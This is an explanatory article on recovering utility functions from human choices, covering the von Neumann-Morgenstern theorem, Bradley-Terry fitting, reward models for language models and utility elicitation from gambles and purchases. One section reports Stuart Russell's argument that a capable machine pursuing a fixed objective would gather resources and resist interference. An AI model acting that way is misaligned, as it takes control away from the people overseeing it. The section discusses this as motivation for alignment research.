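# Inferring a utility function from human preference data and measuring how well it is recovered

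## What it means to recover a utility function

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. Recovering the function means estimating those numbers from the person's choices, such as what they buy or which of two options they pick, on the assumption that the function guides those choices. Economists do this to study consumers. AI developers do it to train systems toward goals that nobody has managed to write down in full, and they usually call the function a "reward".

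Ana has four ways to spend a free evening: a concert, dinner with friends, a film, or staying at home. Over a few weeks, she picks the concert over the dinner, the dinner over the film, and the film over staying at home. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0, assigned to the options in that order, agree with all three choices, and so do 100, 2, 1 and 0. If Ana's choices follow from some function, that function is her true utility, and the function a fitting procedure returns is the recovered utility. Three choices are not enough to tell which set of numbers is closer to her true utility.

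### Order and size

Ana's choices give ordinal information, which is only the order of outcomes. A function u represents that order if u(A) > u(B) exactly when Ana prefers A to B, so any transformation of u that keeps larger numbers larger represents it too. Cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the gaps, such as whether the step from dinner up to concert is bigger than the step from film up to dinner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should use only the order, since nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. Order is enough for many purposes. If Ana only has to pick one evening from the list, she can choose the one with the highest number without knowing the sizes of the gaps.

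The sizes of utility gaps matter whenever a decision trades one gap against another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example with two language models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two prompts to one, but adding up the gaps favors A by 100 to 0.4. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons of responses can always select the most preferred model. Their proof constructs a case in which those comparisons do not determine which model is preferred.

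To measure how much better one response is than another, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to swap the worse response for the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with about 56% less squared error than a model trained on wins and losses. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since both models were tested on payment amounts but only one was trained on them. The payments were also hypothetical, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person at every level of spending. Still, the difference should have been small if the win-loss data had already contained the sizes of the gaps between responses.

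### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Gambles offer another route to cardinal information, one that needs no money. A lottery, in this literature, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's preferences over lotteries determine a cardinal utility function, provided they obey four axioms. For any lotteries L, M and N:

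- **Completeness.** The person prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- **Continuity.** If M lies between L and N in the ranking, some probability p makes the person indifferent between M and a gamble giving L with probability p and N otherwise.
- **Independence.** L is at least as good as M exactly when a gamble with some chance p > 0 of L and otherwise N is at least as good as the same gamble with M in place of L.

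If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u over outcomes such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of u. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies the axioms.

The proof shows how to construct u. We assign 0 to Ana's worst evening, staying at home, and 1 to the concert. We then offer her a choice between a certain dinner and a gamble that gives her the concert with probability p and an evening at home otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7 for the dinner, and at p = 0.2 when we repeat the procedure with the film, then u(dinner) = 0.7 and u(film) = 0.2. By independence, replacing each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble leaves her indifferent, so a coin flip between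 dinner and film has utility 0.45, the same as a 45% chance of the concert and otherwise an evening at home.

The 0 and the 1 could be replaced by any other pair of numbers, with the larger on the concert, but the theorem allows no other freedom. If v = a·u + b with a > 0, the expected value of v is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so v ranks all lotteries in the same order as u. Any other transformation changes the ranking of some lotteries. For example, squaring Ana's utilities preserves the order of the four evenings but lowers the dinner from 0.7 to 0.49, which ranks a 60% chance of the concert above the dinner even though Ana would choose the dinner.

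The zero and unit of Ana's utility scale are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. We can therefore say that one gap is twice another, but not that the dinner is "3.5 times as good" as the film, because moving the zero changes that ratio. We also can't compare her numbers with another person's, whose zero and unit are just as arbitrary. The numbers don't measure pleasure either. If Ana dislikes risk itself, that dislike raises the number for the certain dinner, and we can't separate it from her enjoyment of dinner by looking at her choices between gambles.

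All of this depends on axioms that the people supplying preference data do not reliably satisfy. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert judges that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in that setting, because preferences change during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be cyclic when the options are complex. A recovered utility function therefore approximates something that may not exist in exact form.

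### Three targets

Even when a utility function fits the preference data extremely well, it can be unclear what its numbers represent. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B.

Suppose Fred picks box A because he wrongly believes it holds a diamond that is actually in box B. A function meant to predict his choices should score A higher, while a function meant to describe what he values should score B higher, because he values the diamond more than an empty box. Inferring the second function from his choice requires a model of what he believed. Even that function may not match what Fred would value on reflection. He might lose interest in the diamond if he learned how it was mined, and observing which box he picks provides no evidence about that.

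Some economists are satisfied with predicting choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes behaviourists, who hold that preferences only summarise patterns of choice, from mentalists, who hold that preferences are states of mind that, together with beliefs, help produce choices. The behaviourist view is adequate for forecasting sales but a poor basis for a machine that acts on someone's behalf. Such a machine would hand Fred the empty box. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a system that merely copies observed preferences can end up imitating a person's lack of oversight instead of serving the person's interests.

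Philosophers have tried to make the reflective target precise. Richard Arneson's version takes the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed something similar for humanity as a whole. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* summarises the proposal as a highly advanced AI doing what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast, and had better self-knowledge and self-control, so far as most of them would then agree. Evidence about such preferences is hard to get because nobody has a dataset of choices by the idealised Ana. The easiest checks to run, such as accuracy on choices kept out of the fitting, test prediction, and a good score on them only indirectly supports either of the more ambitious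 readings.

### From choices to decisions

Researchers follow the same steps whichever target they have in mind. They start with evidence, here Ana's record of evenings, and assume a choice model, which is a rule for how utility leads to choices, including mistaken ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the most common one for pairs of options, a person is more likely to choose the better option as the utility gap grows. The researchers then fit a utility function by searching for the one that best accounts for the record under the assumed rule, and compare it with the truth. They can make this comparison directly only in simulations, where someone wrote down the true utility beforehand. With real people, they have to test the function against further choices. Finally, someone uses the function to make a decision or train a system. Errors can enter at any step, and more data does not always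 fix them, because different functions can sometimes explain even unlimited data equally well.

In machine learning, a reward function scores each step of a multi-step task, and the scores add up to the value of the whole course of action. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation. Regret is the true utility lost by acting on the recovered utility function instead of the true one.

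An error in a recovered reward function causes regret only if it changes what the policy does. Suppose a household robot brings Ana tea while her baby sleeps. Her true reward is +10 for the tea arriving, −1 for each minute of waiting and −8 for rolling past the nursery. The hallway route takes two minutes and passes the nursery, for a total of 10 − 2 − 8 = 0. The garden route takes five minutes and avoids the nursery, for a total of 10 − 5 = 5. If the fitting procedure gets everything right except the nursery penalty, which it estimates as −1, the hallway scores 7 and the garden 5. The robot then takes the hallway, and the regret under Ana's true reward is 5 − 0 = 5. If the estimate were −4, still only half the true penalty, the hallway would score 4, the robot would take the garden route, and the regret would be zero.

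### Why alignment researchers want one

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Stuart Russell has given the best-known case for basing it on learned preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly, and that a sufficiently capable machine pursuing a fixed objective can be expected to gather resources and resist interference, so people may lose control of it. His example is the social media algorithm that maximises clicks and learns to make its users more predictable. He proposes that machines aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what these are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty is central to the proposal. In a simple formal model, a robot unsure of what a person wants has no incentive to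 stop that person from switching it off.

Language model developers usually have a less ambitious goal. They ask people which of two responses is better, train a reward model (a neural network that scores outputs) on the answers, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. According to Lambert, developers turn to preferences when a task, such as writing a poem, has no right answer to check against.

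In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge the assumption behind both projects that preferences adequately represent what people value. They point out that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons, and without the reasons there is little basis for predicting what the person would endorse in an unfamiliar situation. People construct their preferences from richer concepts such as honesty, health or beauty, often on the spot, and sometimes they fail to reach one. Someone who must choose between a democracy with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom may find neither better, but not find them equal either. No utility function can represent this, because two numbers are always either equal or ordered. Choice data don't show it either, because a person who has to click one of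 two buttons leaves the same record whether or not they had a preference.

One of the defenders' replies is to read "preference" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Daniel Hausman for the view that preferences in economics are always total, meaning that they are formed after weighing everything the person cares about. On this view, a person's ranking already reflects values such as honesty and health. Russell uses the word this way in the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, where he counts not wanting to be enfeebled in the long run as a human preference. This broad reading answers the charge that preferences leave values out, but it also widens the gap between the concept and the data, because someone who quickly picks between two chatbot replies has hardly weighed everything they care about.

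Another reply is that gaps in an agent's preferences commit it to a dominated strategy, one that does worse than an available alternative. John Wentworth takes this view in *Why Not Subagents?*, where he withdrew his earlier defence of incomplete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with philosophers who think an agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. The dispute is unsettled, but it may not matter much for recovering a utility function. Even if Wentworth is right about well-designed agents, Ana need not be one, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

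A third reply is to replace actual preferences with informed ones, which is the reflective target again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they learned something, but it gives no guidance when their values change for other reasons, since neither the old values nor the new ones are better informed. More recently, *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that satisfying people's preferences is the wrong goal even if we know them perfectly, because coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive social dysfunction.

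The two sides are closer on narrow tasks than the titles of their papers suggest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that when people buy groceries, plan a trip or solve maths homework, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost or comfort against time, and that a single scale can represent the result. They object to using such a function outside the setting that produced it. For example, they see little reason to expect a reward model trained on how well responses follow instructions to describe what is good for the user overall.

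## Fitting utilities to pairwise comparisons

The standard way to fit utilities to pairwise comparisons treats each choice as a noisy reading of fixed utilities and searches for the utilities that make all the observed choices most probable. It relies on the fact that people more often choose the option they value less when the two options are close in utility. If Ana chooses a concert over a dinner once, we learn only the order of the two options. If she faces the same choice a hundred times and chooses the concert 73 times, we can also infer something about the size of the gap between them.

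### Utility plus noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927. When Ana considers option A, she perceives u(A) + e(A), her true utility plus a random error that changes from one occasion to the next. She picks A over B when u(A) + e(A) exceeds u(B) + e(B), which happens exactly when e(B) − e(A) is smaller than u(A) − u(B). The probability that she picks A therefore depends only on the utility gap and the distribution of the errors.

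Thurstone's errors follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. If the two errors are independent and each has standard deviation s, their difference is also Gaussian, with standard deviation s√2. This gives

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Choices alone cannot separate large gaps with large errors from small gaps with small errors, so analysts usually set s√2 to 1 and measure utility in units of noise.

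The Bradley-Terry model follows from a different error distribution, the Gumbel, which has a longer tail on the right. A Gumbel error falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Write d for u(A) − u(B). Option A wins if e(B) falls below d + e(A), so we take the probability of that for each value x of e(A) and average over x:

P(A over B) = ∫ e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)) · exp(−e^(−(d + x))) dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), the logistic function of the utility gap, usually written σ(d). The difference between two Gumbel errors therefore follows a logistic distribution. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the same formula to rate chess players in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry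 model* (2023).

### The likelihood and a worked example

Suppose Ana chooses 100 times between each pair of options A, B and C. She picks A over B 73 times, B over C 73 times, and A over C 88 times. Inverting the logistic function converts each win rate into a utility gap equal to the natural logarithm of the odds. The gap is ln(73/27) = 0.99 between A and B, the same between B and C, and ln(88/12) = 1.99 between A and C. If C's utility is set to 0, B's is about 1 and A's is about 2.

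The third comparison was not needed to get those numbers, so it serves as a check. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. Here the first two odds are both 2.7, and their product, 7.3, matches the third. Hamilton and colleagues show that this rule, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1955, is enough to derive the model.

Real records rarely agree this well, and the usual compromise is maximum likelihood. Let w(i,j) be the number of times i beat j. The log-likelihood of a set of utilities is

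ℓ(u) = Σ w(i,j) · ln σ(u(i) − u(j)),

summed over all ordered pairs. This function is concave, so it has no false peaks, and any procedure that keeps moving uphill approaches the maximum if there is one. At the maximum, every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In the example A has 161 wins, B has 100 and C has 39, while utilities of 2, 1 and 0 predict 161.2, 100 and 38.8.

To find the maximum, Zermelo's algorithm starts every strength g(i) = e^(u(i)) at 1. On each pass, it replaces each strength with the item's total wins divided by the sum of n(i,j) / (g(i) + g(j)) over its opponents, where n(i,j) counts the comparisons between i and j. The first pass gives A, B and C utilities of 1.42, 0.94 and 0, the second gives 1.74, 1.04 and 0, and the third gives 1.85, 1.02 and 0. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a rearrangement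 by Mark Newman that usually needs far fewer passes, as well as ordinary gradient methods. It also notes that the Elo update in chess is a gradient step taken after each game.

Because the fit matches each item's total wins, the fitted utilities depend only on those totals when every pair has met equally often. Suppose A had beaten B 85 times, B had beaten C 85 times, and A had beaten C only 76 times. The totals would still be 161, 100 and 39, so the fit would again return 2, 1 and 0. Yet this record badly breaks the rule about odds, since the two win rates of 85% imply that A should beat C 97% of the time. Because the fitted utilities are the same for both records, we can detect the discrepancy only by comparing predicted and observed win rates for each pair.

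The choice between Thurstone and Bradley-Terry matters much less. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar fits, and *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) finds very little practical difference. In the example, Thurstone's model predicts from the two 73% win rates that A beats C 89% of the time, and Bradley-Terry predicts 88%. Telling these apart would take several thousand comparisons. The predictions differ by a larger factor when the utility gap is wide. In a chain of five items, each beating the next 73% of the time, Bradley-Terry gives the bottom item a 1.8% chance of beating the top one, and Thurstone gives it 0.7%.

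### Connected comparisons

The formula depends only on differences between utilities, so utilities of 102, 101 and 100 fit Ana's choices exactly as well as 2, 1 and 0. Analysts remove this ambiguity by fixing one item's utility at zero or making the utilities sum to zero.

A single constraint is enough only if the comparisons link all the items, so that a chain of comparisons connects any two of them. Suppose Ana compares the concert with the dinner, and the film with staying at home, but never compares an option from one pair with an option from the other. We could then add 100 to the utilities of both the film and staying at home without changing the probability of any recorded choice, so we can't tell from the data whether she prefers the film to the concert. One comparison between the pairs would link all four options.

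A connected record may still not give finite utilities. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Lester Ford: the likelihood has a finite maximum only if, however we split the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Ana's original three choices (concert over dinner, dinner over film, film over home) fail this test because they contain no upsets. Without upsets, widening the gaps between utilities always raises the likelihood, so the search never stops and the choices determine only the order of the options.

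Preference data for language models don't meet even the weaker condition, because people almost always compare two responses to the same prompt. HH-RLHF, a collection of judgments about helpful and harmless answers, has 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, according to the dataset overview in Fang and colleagues. Each response appears in only one comparison, so the graph consists of isolated pairs, and fitting a separate utility for each response would be useless. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena avoid this problem because they rate the models themselves. Arena had 136,000 comparisons among only 53 models.

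### Scoring functions

The remedy for isolated pairs is to estimate a function that computes utility from an item's features, rather than a separate number for each item. In the linear version, u(A) is a weighted sum of features. Suppose Ana's utility is 1 for each hour of live music plus 0.5 for each friend present. A two-hour concert with one friend scores 2.5 and a dinner with three friends scores 1.5, so the model predicts that she picks the concert 73% of the time. The model also covers evenings she has never considered. An hour of music with four friends scores 3, so she should choose it over the concert about 62% of the time.

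*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) calls this the structured Bradley-Terry model and derives it from the same Gumbel errors. To estimate the weights, the comparisons now have to vary the features instead of linking the items. If both evenings in every pair had the same number of friends, the weight on friends would cancel out of every utility difference, and no amount of data would determine it.

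A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network r(x, y) that scores a response y to a prompt x. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

−ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)),

which is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. A model that was 73% sure of the right answer gets a push of 0.27, and one that was 99% sure gets a push of 0.01.

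Because the same network scores every response, what it learns from one prompt carries over to others, so Fang and colleagues conclude that the disconnected graph stops being a problem. That is right for predicting which of two answers to a prompt people will prefer, but less clear for comparisons across prompts. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to each score leaves every probability in the training data unchanged. If a reward model gives 4 to a poem and 1 to a proof, the data don't directly support ranking the poem higher, because the part of each score that depends only on the prompt comes from how the network happens to generalise.

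### Priors and the choice of questions

Bayesian methods deal with sparse records by adding a prior, a probability distribution over the utilities before any data arrive. A common choice is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each item. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, which shows how uncertain each utility remains. The prior also keeps the estimates finite when there are no upsets.

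With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 on each utility, the most probable utilities given Ana's three choices are 0.41 for the concert, 0.06 for the dinner, −0.06 for the film and −0.41 for staying at home. The outer gaps are about three times as large as the middle one, although she made each choice only once. Her choices determine the order of the utilities, but the sizes of the gaps come from the prior and from which pairs she compared, so they don't measure how strongly she prefers one option to another.

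A posterior also helps decide which pair to ask about next. A thousand items form 499,500 pairs, but a sorting algorithm can rank them with only about 10,000 comparisons if every answer is correct. People make errors, and a single wrong answer can permanently leave items in the wrong order, so active learning methods use the posterior after each answer to estimate which pair would be most informative.

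Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, compared several such rules in simulations with 5 to 25 items, counting how many pairs each rule put in the wrong order relative to the known true order. The simplest rule, asking about the pair whose winner is hardest to predict, did best at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, a one-step look-ahead rule recovered the order better. It chooses the comparison expected to spread the estimates furthest apart relative to their uncertainty.

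The simple rule's success is a little surprising, because Jayasinghe and colleagues motivate their look-ahead rules by arguing that it might waste a question on two items that have never been compared, even though results against other items already show which is better. But a Bradley-Terry model also learns from those indirect results, so the pair would often not be uncertain in the first place. Their worst performer at moderate noise was a look-ahead version of the uncertainty rule. They suggest that it explores too little, which is hard to reconcile with a later test in which it selected 99% of the possible pairs and the simple rule selected 49%.

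Skipping half the pairs removes a theoretical guarantee, because the proof that the posterior converges to the true utilities requires that every pair keep being compared. Picking some pairs at random restores the guarantee, though it did not improve the final order in the simulations. The method was also robust to careless answers. With ten items, 100 comparisons and moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with coin tosses left the median share of wrongly ordered pairs almost unchanged, at about 4%.

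This tolerance applies only to the order of the options, not to the gaps between their utilities. If coin tosses replaced 30% of Ana's answers in the worked example, the 73% win rates would fall to about 66% and the 88% rate to about 77%. The fitted utilities would then be roughly 1.25, 0.62 and 0, so the options would keep their order but the gaps would shrink by more than a third.

### When no set of utilities fits

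*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the dataset rather than assuming that true utilities produced the choices. Each record holds a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. Let P(x, y, z) be the probability that a record has prompt x, winner y and loser z. The data then determine how often y beats z when the two are compared on prompt x, which is P(x, y, z) / (P(x, y, z) + P(x, z, y)).

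Bradley-Terry can represent these win rates if and only if there is a positive function h such that

P(x, y, z) / P(x, z, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, z)

for every pair that occurs. This is the rule about odds again, since ratios of this form always multiply along a chain. The record of 73, 73 and 88 wins passes. The record of 85, 85 and 76 fails, because the first two odds multiply to 32 and the third is only 3.2.

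Pukdee and colleagues also show that Bradley-Terry always fits if the data are collected by drawing each prompt's winners from one distribution and its losers independently from another. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. A response with probability 0.20 among winners and 0.05 among losers scores ln 4, or about 1.4. Conversely, any win rates that Bradley-Terry can represent could have come from data collected this way. The condition fails when, for example, someone produces the winner by editing the loser, because the two texts are then not independent.

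A good Bradley-Terry fit is evidence about the structure of a dataset, but it does not show that the scores describe anyone's values. Developers can satisfy the condition by design, taking the winners from a strong model and the losers from a weak one. The fit will then be excellent, but the score will measure how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write the text, not whether people would prefer it.

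If the data fail the condition, the fit still converges to something definite. The standard measure of how badly a predicted probability q matches a true probability p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only when p and q are equal. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, the expected Bradley-Terry loss is the average of this divergence over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring function, training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win rates in this sense, known as the Kullback-Leibler projection.

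The weights strongly affect the fitted utilities. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, Ana's win rates of 85% for A over B, 85% for B over C and 76% for A over C give utilities of 2, 1 and 0. If A and C had never been compared, the other two win rates would give about 3.5, 1.7 and 0, even though Ana's behaviour is the same. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, any set of questions that connects the items leads to the same utilities, but if it is wrong, the utilities depend partly on which questions are asked.

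Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on synthetic data. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry win rates so that no utilities could reproduce them, without changing their projection. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores approached the projection about as closely as they did with unaltered data. But the average error in the predicted win rates was still 6.6 percentage points at the largest sample, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data.

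A participant in AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, ran a simpler experiment with a small neural network and a list of ranked items. When the choices had no errors, the network learned the order, with nearly equal gaps in utility between adjacent items. The equal gaps can't have come from the choices, which never favoured a lower-ranked item, so they must reflect the network and the length of its training. The network also recovered the order when the experimenter made 10% of the choices random.

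The experimenter then made some of the preferences run in a loop. The network still found a reasonable overall order, but it gave items near the loop similar utilities. This happens because the fit matches each item's number of wins, and in a perfectly even loop every item has the same number, so they all get the same utility. The experimenter saw this as promising, since people confuse options they value about equally. But someone who firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would also get three equal utilities, without being confused about any of the choices.

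### How much data the fit needs

In the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues, the amount of data needed depends on two quantities, the margin and connectivity. The margin is the true gap between two responses' scores. The estimated order stays correct as long as the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, so wider margins tolerate larger errors. Connectivity compares how much two scoring functions differ on the training pairs with how much they differ on the test responses. It is the smallest ratio of the first difference to the second, over all pairs of functions the network could represent. It is near zero if two functions can agree on all the training pairs and still disagree on the test responses. When the model simply stores a separate score for each item, connectivity reduces to a standard measure of how well connected a graph is, with items as nodes and compared pairs as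 edges. That measure is zero when the graph is disconnected.

The two combine in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order. For any threshold k, accuracy is at least

(share of pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D · C / (k² · λ),

where λ is the connectivity, D is a constant, and C grows with the flexibility of the scoring function and shrinks with more data. If all the gaps halve, the second term quadruples. Since C typically falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, the guarantee then calls for sixteen times as many. This is a worst case, and the data needed in practice can be far smaller.

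In simulations, poor connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but good connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. Connectivity was low when the losing responses were almost all bad or almost all good, which suggests that their quality should vary. Pukdee and colleagues then trained linear scoring functions on top of a language model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and responses.

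| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest gaps but the best connectivity, and beats both datasets that concentrate on safety. UltraFeedback does best, with large gaps and fairly good connectivity, though it also has the advantage of matching the test. But there are only four datasets, and HH-RLHF scores slightly below PKU-SafeRLHF despite better figures in both columns. The test labels also came from another reward model, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people. It still seems sensible to collect comparisons that cover the differences that will matter in use, because adding more pairs that don't cover them may help very little.

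### Using the strength of a preference

When people make the same comparison many times, how often they choose each option indicates the size of the utility gap between the two. Reward model datasets seldom repeat a comparison, so they don't show, for example, that people prefer one answer 73% of the time. The sizes of the gaps then have to come from how the network generalises between similar comparisons, unless the data contain some other sign of how strong the preferences are. The payment judgments that Whitfill and Slocum collected provide this, but asking for them takes extra work.

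*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) estimates preference strength from signals that may already be in the data, such as response times. People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, but raw times are misleading because they also depend on the person and the length of the question. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within a group, such as one person's answers, and uses only the order of those times.

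Suppose Ana answers one question in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. The method assumes that the gap s₁ behind the fast answer is larger than the gap s₂ behind the slow one, and that both exceed zero, since she chose the winner each time. It therefore asks for the ranking s₁, s₂, 0. The probability of that ranking comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists by choosing the first place, then the second, and so on:

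e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

Training adjusts the utilities to make such rankings probable. For a group with only one answer, the formula reduces to e^s / (e^s + 1), which is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the same training run can include comparisons that don't record how strong the preference was.

In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's results with 61% to 83% of the data, and its estimated utility gaps followed the true gaps more closely. Shuffling the times removed much of the benefit, so ResponseRank was using the information in them. However, the simulated times were designed to depend on utility gaps, and it is uncertain whether people's response times do.

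The results on human data were mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a set of judgments by 227 crowdworkers in which four people assessed each pair of responses. Response times did not help, possibly because the timed period also included rating and justifying the choices. Asking people whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Using agreement among the four assessors worked best. It raised the score by 3.0 points and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

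Measuring agreement takes four judgments per comparison, whereas ordinary training can use one. Agreement also differs slightly from preference strength. If three people prefer one response and the fourth prefers the other, all four may be nearly indifferent, or they may hold strong, opposing preferences. ResponseRank assumes a smaller utility gap in both cases than it does for a unanimous choice, and it discards ties.

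## Fitting utilities to gambles, purchases and observed behaviour

A single choice between two options shows which one a person prefers, but not by how much. Other evidence, such as gambles and purchases, shows what the person gave up. Someone who accepts a gamble gives up a safe outcome for a chance at a better one, and someone who buys a concert ticket gives up whatever else the money would have bought. If the person chooses in the way the method assumes, the size of the sacrifice is evidence of how strong the preference is.

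### Gambles

The standard gamble applies the von Neumann-Morgenstern construction in an interview. If a person is indifferent between getting outcome B for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, B gets a utility of 0.6, as Ana's dinner got 0.7.

Health economists use this method to assign utilities to illnesses, usually with full health at 1 and death at 0. Finding the exact point of indifference takes time. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* (2025), an interviewer started each patient with a 100% chance of the best surgical result, lowered it step by step until she preferred the certain outcome, and repeated this for seven outcomes. The exact point isn't essential, however. If a person accepts the gamble at 65% and refuses it at 55%, B's utility lies between 0.55 and 0.65. Participants in *Individual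 Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (2026) never stated a point of indifference, and the analysis used only their choices.

The time trade-off measures the same thing without using gambles. In an example from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, a person is indifferent between ten years with frequent headaches and seven years without them, so life with headaches gets a utility of 7/10. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, report that the two methods typically give different numbers for the same illness. The difference disappeared for all three health states they tested once they corrected for loss aversion, distorted treatment of probabilities, and the unequal value people put on additional years of life. This suggests that the uncorrected numbers depend a good deal on things other than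 how bad the illness is.

The standard gamble relies on the independence axiom, which many people violate. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choice problems. In the first, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first problem and the chance of $5 million in the second, which violates the axiom.

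No utility function allows both choices. Let nothing have utility 0, $5 million utility 1, and $1 million utility x. Choosing a certain $1 million over an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million means that x > 0.89x + 0.10, so x is greater than 10/11. Choosing a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million means that 0.10 > 0.11x, so x is less than 10/11. The standard gamble always compares a certain outcome with a risky one. If certainty has a special appeal, it raises the utility assigned to the certain outcome, making that utility too high for predicting choices between two risky options.

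### Purchases

Economists more often have purchase records than interviews. These records list the prices a person faced on each occasion and the quantities the person bought. If Ana could have afforded a different bundle of goods, she must like the one she bought at least as much. If the other bundle would have cost less, she must like her own strictly more, assuming that she always wants more of something.

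Suppose that in May concert tickets and restaurant meals both cost $20, and Ana buys three tickets and one meal for $80. In June tickets cost $40 and meals $10, and she buys one ticket and two meals for $60. She could have bought the June bundle in May for $60, so she prefers the May bundle. The May bundle would have cost $130 in June, so her June purchase doesn't contradict this. But if tickets had cost $10 in June and meals $40, she would have paid $90 for the June bundle when the May bundle cost only $70. Each purchase would then show that she preferred that month's bundle to the other, and no utility function that rises with every good could explain both.

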